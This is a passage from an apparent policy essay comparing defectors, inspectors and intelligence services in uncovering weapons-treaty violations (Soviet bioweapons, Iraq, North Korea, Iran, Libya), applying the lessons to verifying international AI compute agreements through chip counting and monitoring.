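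On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow. They wanted to settle the matter quietly. Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev an account of the program the following day. Hoffman calls the account very selective and takes it as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners. Two days later Secretary of State James Baker raised the subject with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze on a drive to the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the army's virus institutes. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true, but would check. Bush brought it up with Gorbachev at Camp David in June. In August Shevardnadze gave Baker a reply that Zaikov's group had prepared: "We have no biological weapons."

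Katayev's papers also suggest that the prospect of inspections put pressure on the program that years of suspicion had not. The Politburo was already discussing destroying its germ stockpiles and weapon-filling lines in November 1986, three years before Pasechnik left, because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet sites. But the military obtained repeated extensions and kept its advanced research going.

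### What the visitors could not see

After the protests, Gorbachev agreed to let British and American specialists visit Biopreparat. Negotiations over the terms took months, and the institutes used the time to remove evidence and rehearse their explanations. In January 1991 a team of fifteen went to four sites, all of which Pasechnik had known well. The Defense Ministry refused to open any of its own sites.

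Kanatjan Alibekov, the first deputy chief of Biopreparat, escorted them. He later took the name Ken Alibek, and his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), describes how the hosts deceived the visitors. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, directors gave long speeches and served large lunches, and the hosts hoped to get the visitors drunk. The hosts also warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend weeks in quarantine, although Alibek had already had the laboratories disinfected.

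At Obolensk, the center for work on bacteria, officials used quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and the main aerosol test chambers. Davis, who led the British group, pointed on a map to a building that contained the newest explosive test chamber. Alibek assumed that the map came from satellite photographs, since Pasechnik couldn't have known about the chamber. Inside the building, the team came to a locked door whose key was missing, and the light bulb was dead. When Davis took out a flashlight, his guide tried to grab it. The light showed walls pitted by explosions, though the guide said the builders' hammers had made the marks.

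At Vector the technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, although international rules allowed only two other laboratories to keep the virus. Senior officials then contradicted the staff. The hosts put off a request for samples and kept the visitors on the ground floor of a building where scientists worked on the deadliest viruses upstairs. In Leningrad, Pasechnik's old institute still had a machine that could grind dried germs into a fine powder, which the deputy director said was for salt.

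Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the visitors could prove nothing. But the visitors went home more suspicious than before, because they could compare what they saw with what Pasechnik had told them to expect. Without him, they would have had no list of sites and little basis for judging the excuses.

### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's arrival

A change of government led to the admission. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and he believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about the deaths. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, he told Bush that the American accusations were true. He banned the program in April and confirmed the violation in newspaper interviews that spring. In one, he said, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush", and added that his own experts had tried to keep the truth from him.

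That summer another defector from Pasechnik's former institute reported that the forbidden work was continuing. London and Washington protested again. In September, Britain, the United States and Russia issued a joint statement in which Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time.

Alibek left for the United States with his family that autumn. By his own account, he had been in line for promotion to general. He arrived after Yeltsin's admission, so he didn't prompt it, but he could describe much more of the system than Pasechnik because he had run one of the largest production plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and then helped manage the whole organization. He gave his debriefers an overview of research, production and plans for wartime use. He had also been one of the hosts of the 1991 visitors, so he could tell them what the hosts had hidden.

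American scientists were able to check some of what he described. In 1995 they reached Stepnogorsk, by then in independent Kazakhstan, and found a plant that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

### Where disclosure stopped

The 1992 joint statement led to two more rounds of visits to Russian sites, in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of the four sites, the visitors saw features that were hard to explain as civilian work, including large production units in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. They never found what they called a smoking gun, and Russian officials used narrow legal definitions of a "site" to keep them out of neighboring buildings.

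Russia insisted on equal rights in the effort to follow up what defectors had revealed, and its inspectors visited two plants of the American drug company Pfizer in February 1994. Pfizer agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The company and the industry association reacted so badly to the visits that their opposition contributed to Washington's rejection in 2001 of a protocol that would have added a system of inspections to the convention.

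Meanwhile, the three governments argued about rules for visiting military laboratories, and no such visit took place. Russia's foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart about the process in April 1996 and received no answer. The American and British governments did not want to weaken Yeltsin by pressing the issue, and both had other business with Moscow.

Russian officials also returned to denial. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the defense ministry's department for biological weapons, suggested in an interview that saboteurs might have caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak to discredit the institute there. According to Zilinskas, officials under Vladimir Putin have claimed that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

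Both Pasechnik and Alibek came from Biopreparat, the outer part of the program. Zilinskas notes that even its managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions, and that none of the officers who ran the military side has spoken about it except to deny it. Davis wrote in 1999 that outsiders still did not know what had happened in the army's laboratories, or what had become of the plans for production and use and the stored cultures for growing new weapons. Insiders had revealed only the part of the program they knew, and the outside world had no defector from the army's institutes and no access to them.

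### How far to trust Alibek

Alibek's most alarming claim was about the SS-18, a giant missile that could carry ten warheads to the United States. He wrote that in 1988 he attended a meeting at army headquarters about loading SS-18s with anthrax, and that one missile could kill the population of New York. The claim does not appear in his American debriefings, and American intelligence did not believe that such a weapon existed. Soviet engineers had apparently started work on one in the 1970s and never finished it. But Davis wrote in 1999 that missiles with plague warheads had been available before 1985. The public evidence doesn't settle the disagreement.

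Alibek's date for the Sverdlovsk accident also conflicts with the one that Meselson's team had established. Jeanne Guillemin and Max Perutz discuss the date in a New York Review of Books exchange. Guillemin, a sociologist, was not a neutral party, since she took part in the team's investigation and is married to Meselson. Perutz, the biologist who had reviewed Alibek's book, also wondered whether Alibek had exaggerated the program's size, but British officials who knew the subject told him that it was even larger than Alibek had described.

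The Los Angeles Times (2007) examined Alibek's public statements alongside his business interests. He was by then warning that a biological attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people while raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine, whose products he hoped to sell to the American government's emergency stockpile. His later forecasts therefore deserve more suspicion than his descriptions of places where he had worked, which others could compare with Pasechnik's testimony and with what they saw on the visits.

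### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's reactor

Taiwan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States doubted that promise long before Chang Hsien-yi left. The Nuclear Policy 101 reading list includes State Department cables from December 1977 on Taiwan's research reactor and from September 1978 on a protest to President Chiang Ching-kuo. Taiwan had already dropped some work under American pressure. Chang, a colonel and deputy director of the military's nuclear research institute, could tell the Americans that the work had resumed.

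The CIA had recruited him years before, so he was both an insider and an intelligence agent. In January 1988 the agency brought him, his wife and their three children to the United States. He reported that the institute was building a plant to separate plutonium, the explosive in many nuclear weapons, and was doing computer work on bomb designs.

Chiang died within days of Chang's departure. Washington pressed the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to end the work, and that year Taiwan shut the reactor down and abandoned the separation plant. Taiwan acted this quickly in large part because it depended on the United States for its defense and could not easily refuse, whereas Gorbachev could stall for years.

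Taiwan's military issued a warrant for Chang's arrest as a deserter, and many Taiwanese still call him a traitor for depriving the island of a defense against China. The warrant lapsed in 2000, but he stayed in the United States and had not returned to Taiwan when he published his account in 2016.

### Vil Mirzayanov and the Novichok agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the main Soviet institute for developing chemical weapons, in Moscow. His job was to keep foreign spies from detecting its work, which meant measuring the traces that escaped from it. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, revealed in the weekly *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a new kind of nerve agent, more powerful than existing ones, and that the work had continued while Moscow was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The agents became known as Novichok.

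That ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature four months later and took effect in 1997, so Mirzayanov had warned of a future treaty breach rather than exposed a current one. The convention prohibits any poison intended as a weapon, but its inspectors work largely from lists of chemicals, and the new agents were not on them. Russia signed without declaring them. Governments added Novichok agents to the lists only in 2019, 27 years after the article. They did so after a 2018 attack with one in the English city of Salisbury nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and led to the death of a local woman.

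The security service arrested Mirzayanov, who had already lost his job, in October 1992 for revealing state secrets. He was briefly jailed twice and faced a closed trial. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994 after protests from scientists and human rights groups abroad. He moved to the United States and later published the chemical formulas, which he had withheld in 1992.

### Mordechai Vanunu and Israel

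Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona. Before he left in 1985, he secretly took about sixty photographs, including some of an underground plant that separated plutonium. The London *Sunday Times* had nuclear scientists question him and check his story, and published it on 5 October 1986. The scientists estimated from his production figures that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outside analysts had assumed.

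Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no other treaty banned its nuclear program, so Vanunu's disclosure did not reveal a violation and no inspectors had the right to follow up his photographs. The CIA had concluded by 1974 that Israel had already made nuclear weapons, but Vanunu gave the public a good idea of how many it might have. Israel neither confirmed nor denied the story and kept its weapons. Nearly two decades later, the National Academies still described Vanunu cautiously, as a technician who "claimed" to have personal knowledge of the program.

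He was in prison before his story appeared. An Israeli agent posing as an American tourist persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial and sentenced him to eighteen years. He spent more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country and from talking to foreigners without permission. Courts later sent him back to prison for breaking these restrictions.

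## The case for inspectors: Iraq, North Korea and the counting of materials

An insider's account needs checking. Pasechnik convinced London and Washington, but they had no sample or document to show a skeptical third government, and Moscow went on denying the program for more than two years. Inspectors can bring back weighed material, laboratory results and copies of records, which other governments can examine even if they distrust the service that debriefed the defector. Import records or plutonium dust can also lead inspectors to things that no insider has volunteered. People who would never approach a foreign government may start talking once inspectors confront them with evidence.

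Iraq from 1991 to 1995 is the best test of these claims. Inspectors there had wider powers than any before them, and several insiders defected in the same years, so we can compare what inspectors and defectors contributed.

### The separators nobody was looking for

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists at the same site were secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Jay Davis, an American physicist, and David Kay, who both served as inspectors in Iraq, explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* how the agency missed this. The IAEA's job was to check declared nuclear material, not to search buildings. It could ask for a special inspection but never had, and no member of the treaty had asked for one in Iraq.

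Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's nuclear weapons program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Western governments still did not know its main method of enriching uranium when the Gulf War ended in February 1991. This is evidence against assuming that a large workforce will leak.

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA set up an Action Team to handle the nuclear weapons. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, handled the rest. In theory inspectors could enter any site and stop anything from leaving it. They had no armed escort, but Iraq could not expect the Council to lift the oil embargo until the inspectors were satisfied.

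In May the first team visited Tarmiya, a bombed complex north of Baghdad that analysts had taken for a centrifuge or missile plant. The team ruled out both and found a hall about 80 by 120 meters, with about 130 one-megawatt transformers in buildings on either side. That much power suggested electromagnetic separation, in which a machine called a calutron fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used calutrons for its first uranium bomb and then dropped them as slow and inefficient, and Western analysts assumed nobody else would use them. But Iraq had cheap electricity and the published American data, and it could buy the parts without an export license.

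While the first team was in the country, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled and said he had worked on a huge project of this kind. Davis and Kay write that his testimony made it much easier to piece the evidence together. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), which relied on unnamed officials, goes further and credits him with disclosing the separators. The inspectors might have worked out the purpose of Tarmiya without him, though probably later.

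The inspectors still needed proof. Through May and early June, surveillance showed Iraqi crews repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects that looked like magnet parts. On 23 June guards kept the inspectors out of a military site where they could see boxed equipment through the fence. When the guards let them in three days later, the equipment was gone. On 28 June the team arrived without notice at a transport compound at Fallujah, and guards again refused entry. Some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove 30 kilometers around the compound and photographed the whole convoy. Iraqi security men shot at them, then stopped and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film.

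Nine days later, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared its enrichment programs and began giving the inspectors seminars on them. Tarmiya had eight separators running when the bombing started, and Iraq had planned for 70. At full output the plant could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, though Davis and Kay do not know whether Iraq would have reached full output. Surveillance located the equipment, an insider explained it, and the inspectors produced evidence that the Council could act on.

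Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb. In September, a tip from another defector led a team straight to the right room in a Baghdad building, according to a Pentagon official quoted by the New York Times. The documents there described firing circuits, shaped explosive charges and the devices that start a chain reaction. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days, but the inspectors kept the documents. The tip saved them from searching office buildings across Baghdad, and the documents were much harder for Iraq to deny than the defector's word would have been.

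### Seventeen missing tons

Inspectors came closest to working alone when they investigated Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq said it had only ever had a small defensive research program with ten staff. UNSCOM tested this claim by counting growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. An April 1995 report sets out the arithmetic (United Nations, 1995).

Iraq imported nearly 39 tons of medium in 1988. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Iraq called the order a one-time mistake. But the medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals need packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils once opened. Iraq also bought more in 1989 and 1990, which may be why The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives a higher total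 of 42 tonnes.

UNSCOM found about 22 of the 39 tons still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war. By this account, none had gone to a region without riots. Iraq produced delivery papers and later admitted it had "recreated" them.

Other evidence pointed the same way. Iraq had bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles of the right size to spread as a weapon. It described its plant at Al Hakam as an animal-feed factory, but the design included costly air filters suited to work with infectious germs. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains known to suit germ warfare, though Iraq flatly denied it. The supplier was hardly an insider, since it could report the order without knowing anything about the program. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation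 into the 2003 war, UNSCOM's inspections and interviews led it to conclude firmly that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally wrong.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological program from 1986 to 1990 and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. Sanctions were a large part of the reason for the admission, since Iraq had hinted in May that it would address the subject if the inspectors closed their chemical, missile and nuclear files. But UNSCOM had also made Iraq's earlier account untenable, five weeks before the most famous defection in the case.

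### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

On 7 August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, left Baghdad for Jordan, which gave him asylum. Three days earlier, Iraq had delivered what it called a full, final and complete account of its biological work. The account still denied any weapons. Iraq was also threatening to end all cooperation on 31 August unless the Security Council moved toward lifting sanctions.

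Within a week Iraq had dropped the threat, invited Ekeus back, and blamed Kamel for hiding information from inspectors and from his own colleagues. On 17 August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germ agents. Three days later, after Ekeus complained in public that he had not received any documents, an Iraqi general told him to stop at a farm on his way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house there, his team found boxes holding more than half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear program.

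The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), UNSCOM's report that October, lets readers separate what was known before Kamel left from what was learned afterward.

| Subject | Before 7 August 1995 | After 7 August 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | Iraq admits making two at Al Hakam | Iraq admits more agents and more sites |
| Biological weapons | Inspectors suspect them; Iraq denies them | Iraq admits 166 bombs and 25 warheads |
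| VX, a nerve agent | Iraq declares a limited program | Documents reveal a much larger one |
| Missiles | Iraq claims to have destroyed 89 in 1991 | The true figure is 83; the inflated one hid Iraqi-built engines |
| Records | Iraq says it destroyed them; inspectors doubt it | Inspectors collect over half a million pages |

Kamel's departure achieved much more than his testimony. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* records Ekeus's interview with him in Amman on 22 August, five days after Baghdad's main admission. When Kamel said that there had been very few biological warheads, Ekeus suggested 25 and he agreed. Iraq had by then told the IAEA that it had ordered a crash project in 1990 to make a bomb from its reactor fuel, but Kamel said this was "not true". Baghdad had evidently confessed because it feared what he might say.

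His most important statement was that Iraq had destroyed all its biological and chemical weapons and its missiles, though it had kept blueprints, molds and two hidden launchers. He first said the destruction happened after the inspectors arrived, then a moment later said it happened before. He also told the inspectors, "You are very effective in Iraq." If he was right, the inspections had disarmed Iraq more thoroughly than the inspectors knew.

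The notes became public in early 2003, weeks before the American-led invasion. According to Democracy Now!, Newsweek reported that inspectors had kept Kamel's claim quiet to bluff Iraq into disclosing more. The CIA called the report false. Searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion, so Kamel had been broadly right, unlike several other Iraqi sources whom Western governments had believed. He had returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

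The defection also exposed a serious failure by the inspectors. In June 1995 Ekeus had told the Security Council that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was done. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. The commission said it had generally reached its favorable conclusions by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. In biology, it had checked Iraq's account against imports and suppliers, and had reached the right conclusion before Kamel defected.

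Pressure on insiders worked, but only as far as the evidence went. The October United Nations report observes that for most of that year Iraq gave up new information on missiles only when UNSCOM clearly had it from another source. And the Iraqi engineers who gave seminars and answered questions did so with their government's permission. (In 2002 the Security Council tried to get around this by allowing inspectors to interview Iraqis abroad.)

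Inspectors kept finding evidence that contradicted Iraq's declarations until they left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing. Laboratories detected traces of decomposed VX on fragments of warheads that Iraq said had never held chemical agents. In July 1998 an inspector found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed, so those bombs might still exist. Iraqi officials took the document from her, and Iraq handed it over only after inspections resumed in late 2002. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret in 1991, without witnesses or reliable records, so UNSCOM could not show that none were left. Governments that already expected Saddam to cheat took the gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of hidden weapons.

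### North Korea's plutonium

Defectors helped inspectors in Iraq, but in North Korea laboratory work alone revealed the contradiction in the government's account of its plutonium. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let the IAEA begin inspecting until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods, and had obtained about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms a bomb takes.

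Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the separation plant with cloth and sent the dust to laboratories. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the ratio of americium to remaining plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. After t years the ratio is 2^(t/14.3) − 1, which is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every sample should have had the same age. The samples had several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had handed over for inspection, so North Korea had to have waste that the inspectors had not seen, and probably plutonium too.

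The dust could show that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. The inspectors needed the rest of the waste to find that out. American satellite photographs pointed to two sites near the plant. At one, pictures from different dates showed that workers had buried the lower floor of a building so that it looked like it had a single story. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked to inspect both sites in February 1993, and the United States showed the photographs to the agency's board. North Korea replied that the sites were military. In March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and although it suspended the withdrawal in June, it never let inspectors take the samples they wanted. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made. It tested its first bomb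 in 2006.

Inspectors had given other governments evidence they could check, and the IAEA's board accepted it and reported North Korea to the Security Council. But North Korea could refuse to cooperate, whereas Iraq had just lost a war and was under an oil embargo.

### Auditing a state that cooperates

South Africa allowed this accounting to be done in full. As described earlier, the IAEA used old production records to confirm the country's declaration to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The method relies on conservation of matter. In an example from the National Academies, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contain 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. An enrichment plant might turn this into 4 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, containing 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of waste, containing the other 3.5. An operator who overstates the uranium-235 in the waste can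 hide bomb material, while understating it makes bomb material appear to be missing.

In South Africa, the difficulty was accounting for the plant's waste, 370 tons of it in about 600 cylinders. The inspectors' calculations suggested that it contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts recorded. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the waste's average uranium-235 content would shift the balance by 37 kilograms, the amount in about 41 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium. Measuring every cylinder would have been expensive, so the IAEA tested samples, which supported its calculations. Without this work, South Africa would have seemed to be hiding material.

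The same percentage error matters more in a bigger program, so even a very good audit of a superpower could leave enough plutonium unaccounted for to build an arsenal. Physicists can estimate a graphite reactor's lifetime plutonium production from changes in the trace titanium in its graphite, reportedly to within about 2 percent. That would be excellent for North Korea. But the American graphite reactors at Hanford made 76.4 tons of plutonium, and 2 percent of that is about 1.5 tons, enough for about 190 bombs at the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms each.

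### Counting chips and chip-hours

An AI inspectorate would have to account for both the chips and the work they do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centers, because few companies can make advanced chips and because developers will be able to spread one training run across many sites as methods improve. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by timing its responses, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. But anyone who extracted the secret key inside a chip could fake its responses.

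Iraq's experience suggests a weak point in such a register. Chips fail and owners scrap them, so a state could report working chips as destroyed, much as Iraq misreported its missiles. Chips would need the same rule that Iraq broke in 1991, which required inspectors to witness any destruction.

Accounting for how chips are used is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data center logs every job, inspectors verify the log, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. By the earlier figures for an H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 0.8 percent of the 876 million available each year in a data center with 100,000 such chips. An audit as good as South Africa's, with a 5 percent margin, could miss six such runs a year.

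The three technical layers in Baker and colleagues' 2025 paper for RAND could narrow that margin:

- **Features inside the chips.** Some chips can already refuse to start with unapproved software, or seal off a running job and certify which program it is. They could also keep a log for confidential analysis. This would offer the clearest view of what a chip does. But states would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and nobody yet has a dependable way to check at scale that a finished chip matches its published design. Owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.
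- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have examined would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Some versions could fit existing data centers, while the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips. Researchers still need a way to prove from this traffic that a cluster ran only the job its owner claimed.
- **Power meters and other sensors.** Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared training on a small cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match. They would then compare the computing that the declared jobs need with the total that the sensors imply. This is the closest counterpart to South Africa's uranium balance. It lacks tests that would catch code or data designed to fool the rerun, and good estimates of how much power an honest job should use.

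Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around all three until there is substantial progress on these problems, which is one reason they add measures that rely on staff. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of the mechanisms they review need years of research, but that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. One of their simpler suggestions is to limit how fast data can move in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. That would leave enough capacity for a finished model to answer questions, but not for the groups to train a new one together.

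The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit which argues that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. Its draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

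At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the higher one, 10^24 operations. But 20 such groups could reach 10^24 in three months if they could work together without losing speed, which is difficult over ordinary connections. Those 320 chips would draw about 450 kilowatts, which is far easier to hide than the 14 megawatts of a 10,000-chip cluster. Portnoy noticed that stricter limits on missiles also make smaller violations matter. A ban at 10^24 would therefore need a nearly complete count of the world's advanced chips, including those sold before the ban.

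Better counting may also create political problems. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare large training runs. To check the declarations, each needs data on the other's chips, power use and network traffic. The same data can reveal how fast a rival could mobilize its computers or how a laboratory organizes its most valuable work, and better analysis makes it more revealing. The inspected state therefore restricts what it shares. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement at home use to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows again.

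Iraq lends some support to Daley's argument. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, which damaged the commission's standing with other governments. But Daley does not measure the effect he describes. Whether better monitoring helps on balance depends on how much a given method leaks, which researchers can test. He recommends that they do so, and that the parties design monitoring so that the inspected state can verify what inspectors collected and kept. He concedes that these safeguards would not bind a state's intelligence services, which would keep collecting what they could by their own means.

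## The case for intelligence services: Iran, Syria, Libya and the missile treaties

An intelligence service can work without a state's permission. Its satellites pass over undeclared sites as easily as declared ones, and it can keep working when a state expels inspectors, leaves a treaty or never joins one. Inspectors have often depended on intelligence. In North Korea, for example, the IAEA was led to the two suspected waste sites by American satellite photographs. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that states routinely pass intelligence to the agency. Diplomats said in 2008 that even China had done so about Iran. Hansen worked on American intelligence estimates for years, so he is sympathetic to the services, though he also lists many failures.

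Intelligence services can sometimes act before a violation or a test. In July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed South Africa preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, which apparently had not noticed, and American satellites confirmed the report. South Africa never tested a bomb there. In 1995 American intelligence watched India prepare test shafts, and India held off after the US ambassador warned of sanctions and President Clinton telephoned the prime minister. The South African case is especially useful for arms control because each rival could check the evidence with its own satellites and did not have to trust the other.

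### A radar and a missile

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. Because early-warning radars might also help guide such defenses, the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

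The radar's position and direction violated the treaty, so the photographs raised the first suspicion, showed the location and provided most of the proof. Moscow let three members of the US Congress visit in 1987. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty. That admission took six years, although nobody had disputed that the building existed.

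Photographs were much less useful in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In July 2014 the US State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but did not name the missile or publish its evidence. American officials first named it in late 2017.

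A year later Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the accusation. Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed test launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher on the ground. Together, the tests showed a ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometers, but visitors could not judge the range from the container.

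The United States has never said how much of its case came from sensors and how much from people. NATO governments jointly endorsed the accusation in December 2018, more than four years after the United States made it public. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it, as Scher and colleagues note in their draft AI treaty.

### Natanz, Arak and Fordow

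In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political arm of an exiled opposition movement, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz site was for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Arak site was for heavy water, which certain reactors need, including some well suited to making plutonium.

The exiles made the sites public, but they were probably not the first outsiders to know about them. According to Hansen, American intelligence was already monitoring construction at Natanz in 2001, and some analysts suspected secret work. The exiles credited their own network inside Iran, but some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave them the information to make it public without exposing Israel's sources. The exiles described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. In December 2002 a Washington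 research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, used commercial satellite pictures to argue that it was for enriching uranium.

An Iranian insider may have been the original source on Natanz, but the public record doesn't settle it. Inspectors supplied the proof. They reached the site in February 2003, and their swabs later picked up particles of enriched uranium that Iran had not declared.

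Governments decided when to reveal Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in a short letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had been building it in secret, and American officials said their services had followed it for years. Iran had probably learned that the Americans knew before it sent the letter. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. Satellites could photograph the tunnels, but officials haven't said how they learned what the tunnels were for. Inspectors confirmed the tunnels' purpose on a visit that October.

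In 2007, between the exposure of Natanz and that of Fordow, American intelligence services judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003, though it was still enriching uranium. Their own government found this conclusion awkward. The services had a separate team check whether the new information behind it might be a deception.

### A Swiss agent and a German ship

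Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge plans from a Dutch company in the 1970s and used them to help build Pakistan's bomb program. He then set up a network that sold the technology abroad. In 1995 Libya asked to buy everything it needed to make nuclear weapons, and the first centrifuges arrived in 1997.

Hansen describes how the CIA reportedly recruited one of the network's suppliers, a Swiss businessman, in 2000, making him both an insider and an agent. Information from him and his associates helped to expose sales to Iran and Libya, and the CIA secretly sabotaged some of the equipment on its way to customers.

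In March 2003 the Libyan leader, Muammar Qadhafi, secretly offered Britain talks about his weapons. The talks dragged on until the autumn, when a tip revealed that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying equipment from Khan's network to Libya. Officials searched the ship in Italy and found crates of centrifuge parts. Within two weeks Libya let Western experts visit its main sites, and in December it publicly renounced the program. An agent had raised the suspicion and the seized cargo confirmed it, but Libya itself revealed much of the rest. Hansen thinks Qadhafi had probably already decided to change his relations with the West, in which case the seizure only hastened the outcome.

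The operation also let a great deal of harm happen first. When the Dutch discovered what Khan was doing in the 1970s, the CIA reportedly urged them not to act, so that it could learn more about his contacts. It then followed his work for Pakistan for more than a decade without realizing that he was selling to other countries. Even after the CIA and British intelligence had penetrated the network, they waited so they could catch all of it. By 2002 Iran's program no longer needed much help from Khan.

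### The building at al-Kibar

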